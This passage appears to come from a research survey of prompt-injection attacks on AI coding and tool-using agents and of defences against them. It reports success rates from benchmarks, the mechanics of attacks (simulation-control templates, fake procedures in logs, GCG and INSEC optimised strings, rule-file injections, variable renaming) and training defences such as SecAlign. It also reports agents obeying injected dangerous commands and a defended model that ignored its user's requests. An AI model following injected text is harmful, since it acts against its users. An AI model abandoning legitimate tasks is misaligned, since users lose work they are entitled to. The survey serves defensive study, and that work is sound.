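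This protection varied among closed models. The same selection of attacks succeeded 51% of the time on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the 53% on the open Qwen3 VL. Hofer and colleagues cite the competition as evidence of a gap between open and closed models, because 95 attacks on Qwen worked on no closed model. But Dziemian and colleagues selected those 95 for public release, so the number doesn't show how often attacks on Qwen transfer. The full results fit a ranking by robustness better than a division into open and closed models.

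Attacks seem less likely to transfer to newer models and to models that reason for longer. Gemini 3 Pro, with a transfer rate of 16%, resisted more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi K2's rate fell from 35% to 30% with reasoning switched on, which agrees with the small decline Hofer and colleagues saw in the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Most models in the competition, including OpenAI's, ran without reasoning, so the results probably overstate their vulnerability in normal use.

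### Templates that worked in many scenarios

Some readable attacks were close to universal. The researchers grouped successful attacks with nearly the same wording and found 63 versions of one template, which together had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In this template, the attacker presents the conversation as a simulation and their own text as the simulation's control panel. The other large groups included documents presented as replacements for the agent's normal rules.

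These templates resemble the coercive attacks that GPT-5 mostly ignored in Hofer and colleagues' tests. Both findings can be true, since the result for the templates covers only nine of the models and GPT-5 used reasoning in only one of the two tests. The competition's attackers also targeted actions close to the agent's current task, such as marking an important email as read while sorting the inbox. A claim of authority may work better when the demand seems ordinary.

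In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some further evidence for this. They used strategies from the competition as starting points for an automated search in which a language model revises each injection after seeing how the agent reacted. In AgentDojo, their attacks succeeded on average in 54% of Banking cases and 36% of Slack cases, but only 17% of Travel cases and 11% of Workspace cases. They suggest that the attacker's goals in Banking and Slack look more like ordinary user requests.

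The four open models tested were newer but still vulnerable. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate ranged from 17.5% on GLM-5.1 to 47.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The benchmark's own fixed injections had already reached 11.6% and 32.9% on these two models, so searching for better injections made less difference than the choice of model. The search helped much more on the older InjecAgent benchmark, where the fixed injections almost never worked.

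### Developers' own figures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports its tests before release, compares several 2026 models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security quotes the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). They give the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
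|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios across coding, tools and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Replaying a fixed collection like this measures how well existing attacks transfer to a new model. An attacker who adapts to Opus 5 could do better.

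The comparison between developers also needs some caution. Anthropic helped create the benchmark and published the results. After the earlier competition, Gray Swan gave each developer the successful attacks on its own models, so developers may have trained later models on similar text. Such training would improve resistance to known attacks, but might not improve resistance to new ones. Gray Swan has continued to collect attacks, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

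The measured success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the pool of attacks. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for single attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used only very strong attacks. The rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be more than 99%. The observed 63% suggests that the model resisted consistently in some scenarios and gave way easily in others.

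Tests with an adaptive attacker show large differences between carriers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The security blog SuperAlign reports the results from the system card. In a coding agent limited to terminal tools, none of 200 attempts succeeded, with or without extra safeguards. In an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they may come from very few scenarios. Even so, a single injection rate for Opus 4.6 would hide the difference between the two agents.

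Anthropic reports much better results for Opus 5 in browsers. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios that used Anthropic's software. If each scenario is an independent test, a true success rate of up to about 2% is still compatible with that result. The scenarios also tested the model together with Anthropic's safeguards, so a developer who puts Opus 5 into a different browser agent can't assume the same protection.

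Other developers have published less comparable data. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no figures showing how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. The comparison in the Opus 5 card also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as the most capable model it has broadly deployed. Astra's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks in the competition succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini.

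## Code repositories and terminal output

A coding agent spends much of a task reading. To fix a failing test, it may list the project's files, open the README (the file that introduces a project) and the configuration, search the source code, run the test and read the error message. It may repeat several of these steps after each change. The prompt therefore contains text by many authors along with the user's request.

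An outsider can write some of the text an agent reads directly, for instance by contributing a file or publishing a library that the project uses. Other text reaches the agent only when a program runs. An error message often repeats the input that caused the error, and the application may save the message in a log. A stranger who fills in a web form can therefore write text that an agent reads when it later investigates the error.

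### Odd text among code

A GCG string would look out of place in an email, but less so in a repository, which already contains hashes, encoded data, compressed scripts and long search patterns made mostly of punctuation. Few people read these character by character. The Neural Exec triggers, with their brackets and comment markers, would also stand out less in a source file than in an encyclopedia paragraph. An attacker can add tokens in code comments without breaking the program, because it ignores them.

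There is little direct evidence on whether human reviewers overlook such strings. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested automated filters instead, using readable payloads in cloud logs. Microsoft's Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier each flagged one of the 32 payloads, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Shah reports that the filters detected the same payloads without the log formatting, but gives no figures. However, one of the detectors that Syros and colleagues tried did better on whole web pages than on isolated injections, so surrounding text doesn't always hide an attack. A filter that looks for unusual tokens might catch a GCG string in an email, but it would probably raise many false alarms on a repository.

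### Hand-written instructions in cloud logs

LogJack also measures how often agents obey such text. Shah planted the 32 hand-written payloads in realistic logs, error reports and build output on Amazon's cloud platform, and added ten harmless controls. The agent had to investigate a fault and could read the logs and issue commands, which the harness recorded instead of running. Shah tested each payload five times on each of eight models, and counted a hijacking only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the injected one exactly.

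| Model | Issued the injected command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
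| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Some of the harmless logs describe incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the commands they used, so a model may repeat an old command with no attacker involved. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as under attack, so only the first column is good evidence that the injections affected it. Sonnet 4.6 never issued an injected command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attacked runs and in none of the 50 harmless ones, so the injected text seems to have changed its behaviour too.

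GPT-4o ignored a payload worded as a system override in all five trials, but obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure in all five. Devstral's stated reason for acting was that the logs documented the fix. A debugging agent reads logs to find faults and how to fix them, so a false repair instruction fits its task, just as a false bill fitted GPT-5's task in AgentDojo.

The system prompt behind these results told the agent it could fix problems. When the prompt instead asked for a report and forbade repairs, Llama still issued the injected command in 30.0% of runs, while every other model fell below 2%. The agent's assignment therefore affects the measured risk as much as the choice of model does. Differences in assignment may also explain why Opus 4.6 obeyed some of Shah's fixed payloads when Anthropic's tests of the same model in a terminal-based coding agent had found no successful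 attack.

### INFUSE's tasks and payloads

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of carriers. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, including fixing bugs, writing documentation, organising files and setting up software. The agent works in a Docker container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and uses a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent. The model's only tool is a shell, where it writes one command per turn and reads the output. Each task has a turn limit of between 20 and 60 and a spending limit of between $1 and $3 for model calls.

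The benchmark's 56 attack scenarios cover five kinds of harm: data theft, unauthorised changes to data, raised access rights, disabled safeguards and malicious software packages. The goals range from dramatic ones, such as uploading a private key, to ones that resemble routine maintenance, such as lowering a version number or adding a line to a configuration file. A program plants each attack's payload in a suitable place in the task, which can be a file's name or contents, a configuration file, an archive or the output of a command.

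The program can put a payload at the start, middle or end of the existing text, or replace the text. Of the 56 published templates, 50 add the payload at the end, five put it at the start, one replaces the text and none puts it in the middle. The results are therefore weak evidence about comments placed beside the function an agent is editing, which is an obvious place for a malicious contributor to write. An agent would also miss a payload at the end of a long file if it used a command that prints only the first lines.

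### Results without defences

Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models in 26,220 runs without defences. GPT-4o-mini read each run and classified whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. Separately, a program checked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server. The mean attack success rate was 19.6% by GPT-4o-mini's classification and 15.4% by the program's checks. Both averages give each model equal weight, although runs per model range from 94 to 1,977. Weighting by runs lowers the first figure to about 19.2%.

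| Model | Success (judge) | Success (program) | User tasks completed without attack | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
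| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

Sonnet 4.6's low figure is misleading because the spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness. The program also found traces of the attack in 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs, more than three times the judge's rate.

GPT-5's result is more surprising because fixed hand-written payloads succeeded in about a quarter of runs in INFUSE, while even injections that TAP had written specifically for GPT-5 succeeded in less than 5% of runs in AgentDojo. The judge's verdicts on this model closely match the program's, so a lenient judge doesn't explain the difference. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a step the task required and carried it out alongside the user's work. Some of the successful attacks in AgentDojo worked the same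 way. This approach may work better in a repository because setting up and repairing software involves many small preliminary steps, and a request to change a configuration file looks like one of them.

The task mattered even more than the model. Success ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task, and the ten bug-fixing tasks all fell between 6.9% and 14.8%. In the tasks with the highest rates, the user's request told the agent to read material in the project before acting. This led the agent to the payload and perhaps gave that material some authority. The explanation is tentative because Nguyen and colleagues looked for common features only after selecting the high-rate tasks, and they had no comparison group. The mix of compatible attacks and tested models also differed between tasks. Still, the same agents would probably have had a much lower average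 on a benchmark with more bug-fixing tasks and fewer documentation tasks.

INFUSE records whether each piece of text came from a file, a log, an error message or some other source. The paper reports success by model, task and type of harm, but not by source, so it doesn't show whether agents trust the output of their own commands more than the files they open.

### The same attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI

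Few people use Mini-SWE-Agent for everyday work, so Nguyen and colleagues also tried two commercial harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. These offer separate tools for actions such as reading and editing files. The researchers selected attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent and reran each one in a commercial harness with the same task and model. Of 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) worked again.

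| New harness | Model | Success rate in Mini-SWE-Agent | Attacks replayed | Worked again | User tasks completed in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash | 53.0% | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
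| Codex CLI | GPT-5-nano | 11.6% | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

The third column covers the group of 20 attacks that the replays came from. The researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked, so the 22.4% is not an attack success rate for the commercial harnesses. An attack that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent might have succeeded in Claude Code, and the test would have missed it.

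Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as a reduction of about 78%, which assumes that all 456 attacks would have worked again in Mini-SWE-Agent, but they don't report replaying them there. Some of the original successes may have been lucky, and those would often fail on a second try in any harness. If every attack on GPT-4o-mini had the same independent 46.5% chance of success, replaying only the successful attacks in the same harness would work just 46.5% of the time. That rate would be higher if some attacks were reliably stronger than others.

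GPT-4o-mini's rates of about 20% are well below that minimum, so changing the harness probably did reduce success. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-nano, the replay rates are close to the original rates, and luck in the first round could explain the whole apparent reduction.

The new harnesses may have offered little protection, even for GPT-4o-mini. The model completed only 20.5% of user tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% across all attacked runs in Mini-SWE-Agent. This may be another case of what Evtimov and colleagues called "security by incompetence". Gemini 3 Flash completed the most user tasks in the new harness and also had the highest share of attacks that worked again.

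### INFUSE's GCG option

INFUSE can also add a GCG suffix to a payload. Its program runs the search on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 200 steps with 32 candidates per step, or 6,400 candidates per string. The AgentDojo experiments used roughly 205,000 per string, and most of those searches still ended far from their target. INFUSE appends the finished string to the payload and plants both in the carrier.

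The set-up gives the strings little chance to help:

- **Context.** The published description of the search includes no repository file, user task or harness prompt. The string later appears in all of these, among text that played no part in its optimisation.
- **Target.** The search makes the model more likely to say that it will help right away. In a jailbreak, agreeing means accepting the harmful request. A coding agent also has a legitimate request in its prompt, and it can agree to that one instead.
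- **Reply format.** Mini-SWE-Agent tells the model to begin every reply with a labelled thought, followed by one command. A sentence of agreement at the start would break this format, so the string has to work against the harness's instructions as well.
- **Position.** The optimised tokens all come after the payload. In preliminary tests in AgentDojo, Hofer and colleagues found tokens on both sides of it more effective.
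- **Model.** Llama-3-8B-Instruct isn't one of the 19 models in the main results, so every use of the strings there would depend on transfer.

The target is the easiest of these to improve. Hofer and colleagues used a sentence that announces the specific action the attacker wants. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), which tests whether coding agents will carry out risky requests, used GCG with the target "Here is" because the agent under attack normally began its answers that way. That target doesn't name the action, but it at least fits the agent's usual style.

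INFUSE gives no separate success rate for GCG strings in its main results or appendices, and doesn't state how many runs used them. Its records of individual runs are organised by model, task, attack, random seed and defence, with no field for the GCG option. The 19.6% average is therefore evidence about hand-written payloads and doesn't measure what optimised strings add to them. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with each payload alone, with the payload plus its GCG suffix, and with the payload plus random tokens of the same length.

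### Strings optimised among code

Other researchers have included the surrounding code in the search. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) presents HACKODE, a gradient-based attack meant to make an assistant write code with a security flaw. The search starts from a sequence that combines random symbols with the differences between the flawed and correct code. It then updates this sequence over prompts assembled at random from different templates, instructions and questions, much as with the universal objective.

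*DRAINCODE* (2026) describes a similar attack that instead aims to waste the time and money of a coding assistant's operator. The attacker puts a short trigger in code snippets that the assistant may retrieve as examples. For each snippet, a language model first invents unfinished code that a user might be working on, so that the trigger can be optimised in a realistic context. The trigger lowers the probability of the token that ends the assistant's answer, so the assistant keeps writing.

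Both attacks need gradients. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, needed only the model's outputs. They attacked code-completion engines, which suggest the next piece of code while a programmer types. Their method, INSEC, inserts a short comment above the line that the engine is about to complete. The search keeps a pool of 20 candidate comments and works as follows:

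- It makes a changed copy of every comment by replacing random tokens.
- It tries all the comments on a few training tasks and has a program check the completions for the chosen security flaw.
- It keeps the 20 comments that produce the flaw most often, then repeats the process.

The researchers tested 16 types of flaw in five programming languages, with four new tasks for each type. On average, the comments raised the share of flawed completions by around 50 percentage points. The completions still mostly worked, and the attack hardly affected ordinary programming tasks on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

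The search accounts for only part of this gain. The pool started from comments with a purpose, such as a claim that the program had already made the user's input safe. On StarCoder-3B, a small open model, the best starting comments alone brought the share of flawed completions to 50%, and the search raised it further. On that model, five tokens were enough, one was too few, and 80 did worse. Of seven positions, the line directly above the completion gave the best balance between flawed and working code.

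These strings also transferred better than the GCG strings in AgentDojo. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct produced the flaws in 22% of completions without an attack. Comments optimised on StarCoder-3B raised that to 55%, those optimised on CodeLlama-7B to 59%, and those optimised on GPT-3.5 itself to 73%. One likely reason is that the finished comments kept some meaningful words among the odd symbols.

The attacker's goal was also much easier. Insecure code is common in training data and still does what the user asked, so the string only has to make one familiar way of writing a line more likely than another. A rise from 22% to 73% multiplies the odds of a flawed completion by a little under ten. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of taking an attacker's action, the same multiplication would raise it to about 1%. High success in code completion is therefore weak evidence that a similar string could make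 an agent upload a key.

The way the comment reached the model also helped the attack. Jenko and colleagues assumed a malicious editor plug-in that adds the comment to every request, in the best position and hidden from the user. A contributor who commits a comment to a file can't control how far it will be from the next edit, and a reviewer may see it. A plug-in with that much access could also do more direct damage.

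### Readable text optimised for rule files

Many coding harnesses read a rule file, such as AGENTS.md, which tells the agent how to work on a project. Developers often download these files from public collections. An injection in a rule file has an advantage over one in a log or a README, because the harness presents the file as guidance for the agent to follow.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PackHallu, an automated search that writes prompt injections for rule files. The injections are meant to make a coding agent import a malicious package in place of a common one. When a candidate fails, a language model works out why, chooses a new strategy and rewrites the text, which stays readable throughout.

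Like the TAP search in AgentDojo, PackHallu gives credit for partial progress. It counts how often the malicious package's name appears anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning, and rewards a candidate once the count reaches a threshold, so it can also reward text that makes the agent name the package and then reject it. To save time, the search uses a single model to imitate all the agent's steps in one reply instead of running a full agent.

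Wang and colleagues tested the strings their search produced on 8 agent frameworks and 13 models and report high success, including on agents the search had not used. GCG, TAP and hand-written attacks were considerably less effective in the same setting. The researchers attribute this to the lack of useful feedback and to the length of rule files, in which ordinary text dilutes a short injection. If they are right about length, a string that works in a short tool result may do much worse in a long file.

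### Attacks that only rename variables

An attacker can also influence a coding assistant without adding any instructions. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta et al., 2025) studies a contributor who renames variables in shared code. The program behaves as before, so the change looks harmless in review. When another developer later asks an assistant for new code, the assistant includes the renamed code in the prompt, and the new names can lead the model to write faulty code.

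GCG raises the probability of a chosen target. The search in XOXO lowers the model's confidence in its own answer. For code x and an answer of m tokens, it measures confidence as the average log-probability per token:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The search first tries single renamings and records the confidence after each one. If none of them produces faulty code, it combines them, starting with those that lowered confidence most. This works because two renamings that each lower confidence tend to lower it further together. The search needs token probabilities but not the model's weights. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't provide those probabilities, the researchers tried renamings at random.

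Researchers tested eight models on short Python problems that each model had solved before the attack. Each prompt included three other solved problems as context and told the model to follow their style and naming. Attacks found by search made the model fail at least one test on 83.67% of the problems, averaged over models and two sets of problems. On a third set, an attack succeeded only if the model wrote working code with a security flaw, and the average success rate was 52.26%. The 52.26% figure is imprecise. Judging from the percentages, each model had solved only 9 to 13 of these problems beforehand, so one problem changes a model's rate by 8 to 11 points.

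Random renaming did nearly as well as the guided search, which raised the success rate for ordinary bugs by at most 8.79 points, so much of the success comes from trying repeatedly. The search needed an average of 20 to 501 queries to cause a bug and thousands to cause a security flaw, and it could stop at the first failure of any kind. The results show that many prompts have some harmless-looking renaming that breaks the answer, but not how often a renaming chosen in advance would still work if the victim's prompt differed from the attacker's copy. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

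Researchers demonstrated one such attack on a real product, GitHub Copilot. In a small web application, shortening one variable name made Copilot suggest a database query that an outsider could manipulate, where it had previously suggested a safe one. The result was the same across several sessions and when the researchers moved the variable to another file. They reported the problem to GitHub, and that particular attack no longer works.

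## Defended models: separating instructions from data

Most of the attacks on open models described so far targeted the models as released. A defender who has the weights can train a model further to treat retrieved text as data and ignore any instructions inside it. *SecAlign* describes one such method, which suits applications that can put the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate fields of the prompt, with fixed markers between them.

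### Training on pairs of answers

The training data come from an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. A program takes an example with an instruction and some data, such as a request for a Python function and a description of what it should do. It adds an unrelated instruction from another example, such as a question about dinosaurs, to the end of the data. The desirable response is the Python function, and the undesirable response is the answer about dinosaurs. The collection already contains both responses, so nobody has to write attacks or label answers. In 10% of the examples, the program also inserts a fake answer to the first request, which makes the added instruction look like the start of a new turn.

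StruQ, an earlier defence, trained models on similar prompts but only made the desirable response more likely. A language model can write so many different responses that raising the probability of one has little effect on most of the others, including the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore also pushes the undesirable response down. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers normally use to fit models to human preferences. Let x be the prompt, y_w the desirable response and y_l the undesirable one. For any response y, let Δ(y) be the change in its log-probability since training began:

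$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where π_θ is the probability under the model in training and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set β to 0.1. At the start both changes are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training then lowers the log-probability of the undesirable response by 50 and leaves the desirable one unchanged. The input to σ becomes 5, and the loss falls to about 0.007.

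On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the undesirable response to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

### Optimised strings in short prompts

The researchers tested SecAlign on five open models from 2023 and 2024, using 208 requests, each with a short piece of data. At the end of the data they added an instruction to print a particular word, and they counted an attack as successful only if the response began with that word. For GCG, they ran a separate search for each request and appended the resulting string to the added instruction. For Neural Exec, they built one trigger per model. The searches ran on the defended models themselves, so the strings didn't have to transfer from another model.

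| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, StruQ | GCG, SecAlign | Neural Exec, undefended | Neural Exec, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 15% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 84% | 4% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Llama-7B | 97% | 60% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 41% | 1% | 32% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 43% | 9% | 34% | 0% |

The Neural Exec results are weaker evidence for the defence than the GCG results, because the triggers often failed on undefended models too. Pasquini and colleagues reported 91% success using payloads that required longer answers, whereas the payload here required a single word. They also counted partial executions as successes, while here the attacker's word had to come first. Either difference could have lowered the rate here.

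Testing a defence with only one search method can make it look stronger than it is. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with SecAlign, GCG never succeeded, but AdvPrompter, which trains a second language model to write suffixes, succeeded in 8% of cases. GCG's loss on the SecAlign model ended higher than it had started on the StruQ model. This is good evidence that GCG struggled, but there may still be a working string that GCG can't find.

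The defence was trained only on injections at the end of the data, and it protected less well against injections elsewhere. On a larger benchmark with hand-written injections, it cut the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 64.0% to 6.5% when the injection was at the end of the data, and from 54.7% to 11.0% when it was at the start.

The same model also resisted every attack on InjecAgent, where 75.9% of them had succeeded before the training. But InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its user's tasks.

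### An agent that ignored its user

In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original SecAlign training to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the resulting model in AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.2% of user tasks, compared with 59.8% before the training.

The likely cause is that models learned to ignore the last instruction wherever it appeared, because the instruction to ignore always came last in SecAlign's training prompts. In AgentDojo, the system prompt contains instructions, and the user's request comes after them. In one logged case, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and a model trained this way returned an empty response.

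Chen and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They moved about half of the injections to the start of the data, so the model had to use the field and not just the order. They also replaced the training answers, which came from an outdated model, with answers from the model they were about to train. The new answers alone raised the share of tasks completed to only 15.5%, while both changes together raised it to 84.5%.

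Meta SecAlign also adds a message type for untrusted data to the chat template. Software deletes the template's special markers from the data, repeatedly if necessary, so that an attacker can't end that message early. This removes only exact markers, so the model still has to resist text that resembles them, such as the near-copies of instruction tags in the Neural Exec triggers.

These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on agent benchmarks:

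| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: user tasks completed without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo: attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent: attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| WASP: user tasks completed without attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP: agent diverted | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| WASP: attacker's goal completed | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

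The training data contained no tool calls or web pages, so these results are good evidence that the protection carries over to new kinds of task. In the AgentDojo and InjecAgent tests, every version also had a second defence, which repeats the user's request after each tool result. The comparison between columns is still fair, but the low rates were measured with both defences in place.

The rise in completed AgentDojo tasks is probably specific to this model. In the logs, the undefended Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls. The new training happened to remove these faults, but Chen and colleagues couldn't establish why. On three other models, including Qwen3-4B and the newer Qwen3.6-27B, the training lowered task completion by one or two percentage points. It cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7% to 2.2%.

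Training a model to ignore instructions in data might also make it mishandle legitimate text that contains them. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to rewrite sentences that were themselves commands. The defended 70B model did better, rewriting 78.9% correctly, compared with 19.8% for the undefended one, which often carried out the command instead.

### GCG against Meta SecAlign

The AgentDojo attacks used a fixed, readable template. Chen and colleagues returned to the 208 short requests and ran GCG to test an attacker who adapts to the defended model.

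| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.0% | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Against the 70B Meta SecAlign model, trying six hand-written attacks on each of 208 requests succeeded on only one request. GCG, with the same payload, succeeded on 98. An evaluator who tried only the hand-written attacks would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker who has the model's weights.

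The search had the same budget as the original jailbreak experiments and ran only once per request, so more attempts would probably have raised the rates. Meta SecAlign's advantage over SecAlign is uncertain, because with 208 requests, differences of seven or eight points could be partly or wholly due to chance. A stronger reason to prefer Meta SecAlign is that agents built on it still work.

The 28.8% for SecAlign is higher than the 0% that the original paper reported on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The move to a later model, Llama 3.1, may explain the difference, but changes to the prompt format or the search could also have contributed. A GCG result for a defence therefore applies to a particular model and search, and can change considerably when either does.

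Chen and colleagues ran GCG only on these short prompts. In an agent, the string would have to work among tool descriptions and earlier steps, which probably makes GCG less effective, but an attacker could use a better method.

### Attacks designed around a defence

Three studies from 2025 tested attacks tailored to the defence. The earliest was *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, by Zhan and colleagues, whose small AgentDojo experiment was described earlier. Their main tests used InjecAgent and covered eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and additional training. They adapted the search for adversarial strings to each defence and got past all eight, with success rates above 50%.

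In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked SecAlign and StruQ with full access to the weights, using information about the models' attention to guide the search. They reported success rates of up to 70%, whereas GCG had reached at most 14% against SecAlign in the original tests. The defended models were already vulnerable, but GCG's search was too weak to show it. The test assumes that the attacker has the weights, and developers who deploy a defended model with open weights should assume this too.

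The broadest of the three is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections, and got past most of them with success rates above 90%. Gradient methods were their weakest attacks on agents. This agrees with the comparison of GCG and TAP on Qwen3-4B, and makes resistance to GCG a poor measure of an agent's overall security. A defence can stop GCG because token-level search is difficult in long prompts, and still fail against a persistent attacker who writes ordinary sentences.

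Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own model can't resist some attacks, including Nasr and colleagues' attacks and those trained by reinforcement learning. They conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

Despite these findings, the training is still useful. It stops most fixed attacks with little downside, and an attacker then needs access, time or many attempts to succeed. But the 1.9% rate in AgentDojo was measured on text that the attacker didn't adapt, so it doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve.

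### Warnings, markers and filters in terminal tasks

Many developers can't retrain their model, so they change the prompt or filter the agent's input. Nguyen and colleagues compared several such defences in INFUSE's terminal tasks, using 20 attacks on up to ten tasks where agents had proved especially vulnerable. The attack success rate without a defence was 58.2%, roughly three times the average for the full benchmark, so the reductions below would probably be smaller in absolute terms on ordinary tasks.

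| Defence | What it does | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Standing instructions | Put the user's task in brackets, tell the model to follow only that text, and repeat the rule after every command's output | 14.3% |
| Provenance markers | Label each output with its source, such as a file, and add a line telling the model not to follow instructions in untrusted data | 25.7% |
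| Paraphrasing | Has the agent's own model rewrite each output as neutral information | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Blocks outputs that a safety classifier flags | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | The same, with a different classifier | 44.0% |

Standing instructions worked best, but their effect on ordinary work varied by model. They raised the share of user tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 on GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because agents that ignored the attack had more turns left for the user. On Gemma-3-12B, they lowered it by 16.9 points. Provenance markers lowered task completion by 18.3 points on Gemma and 3.6 on GPT-4o-mini.

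Nguyen and colleagues describe the markers as a purely structural defence, but the added line is itself a standing instruction, so the test can't show how much the markers contribute alone. The averages for the different defences also cover partly different tasks, because the researchers ran the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks for most models.

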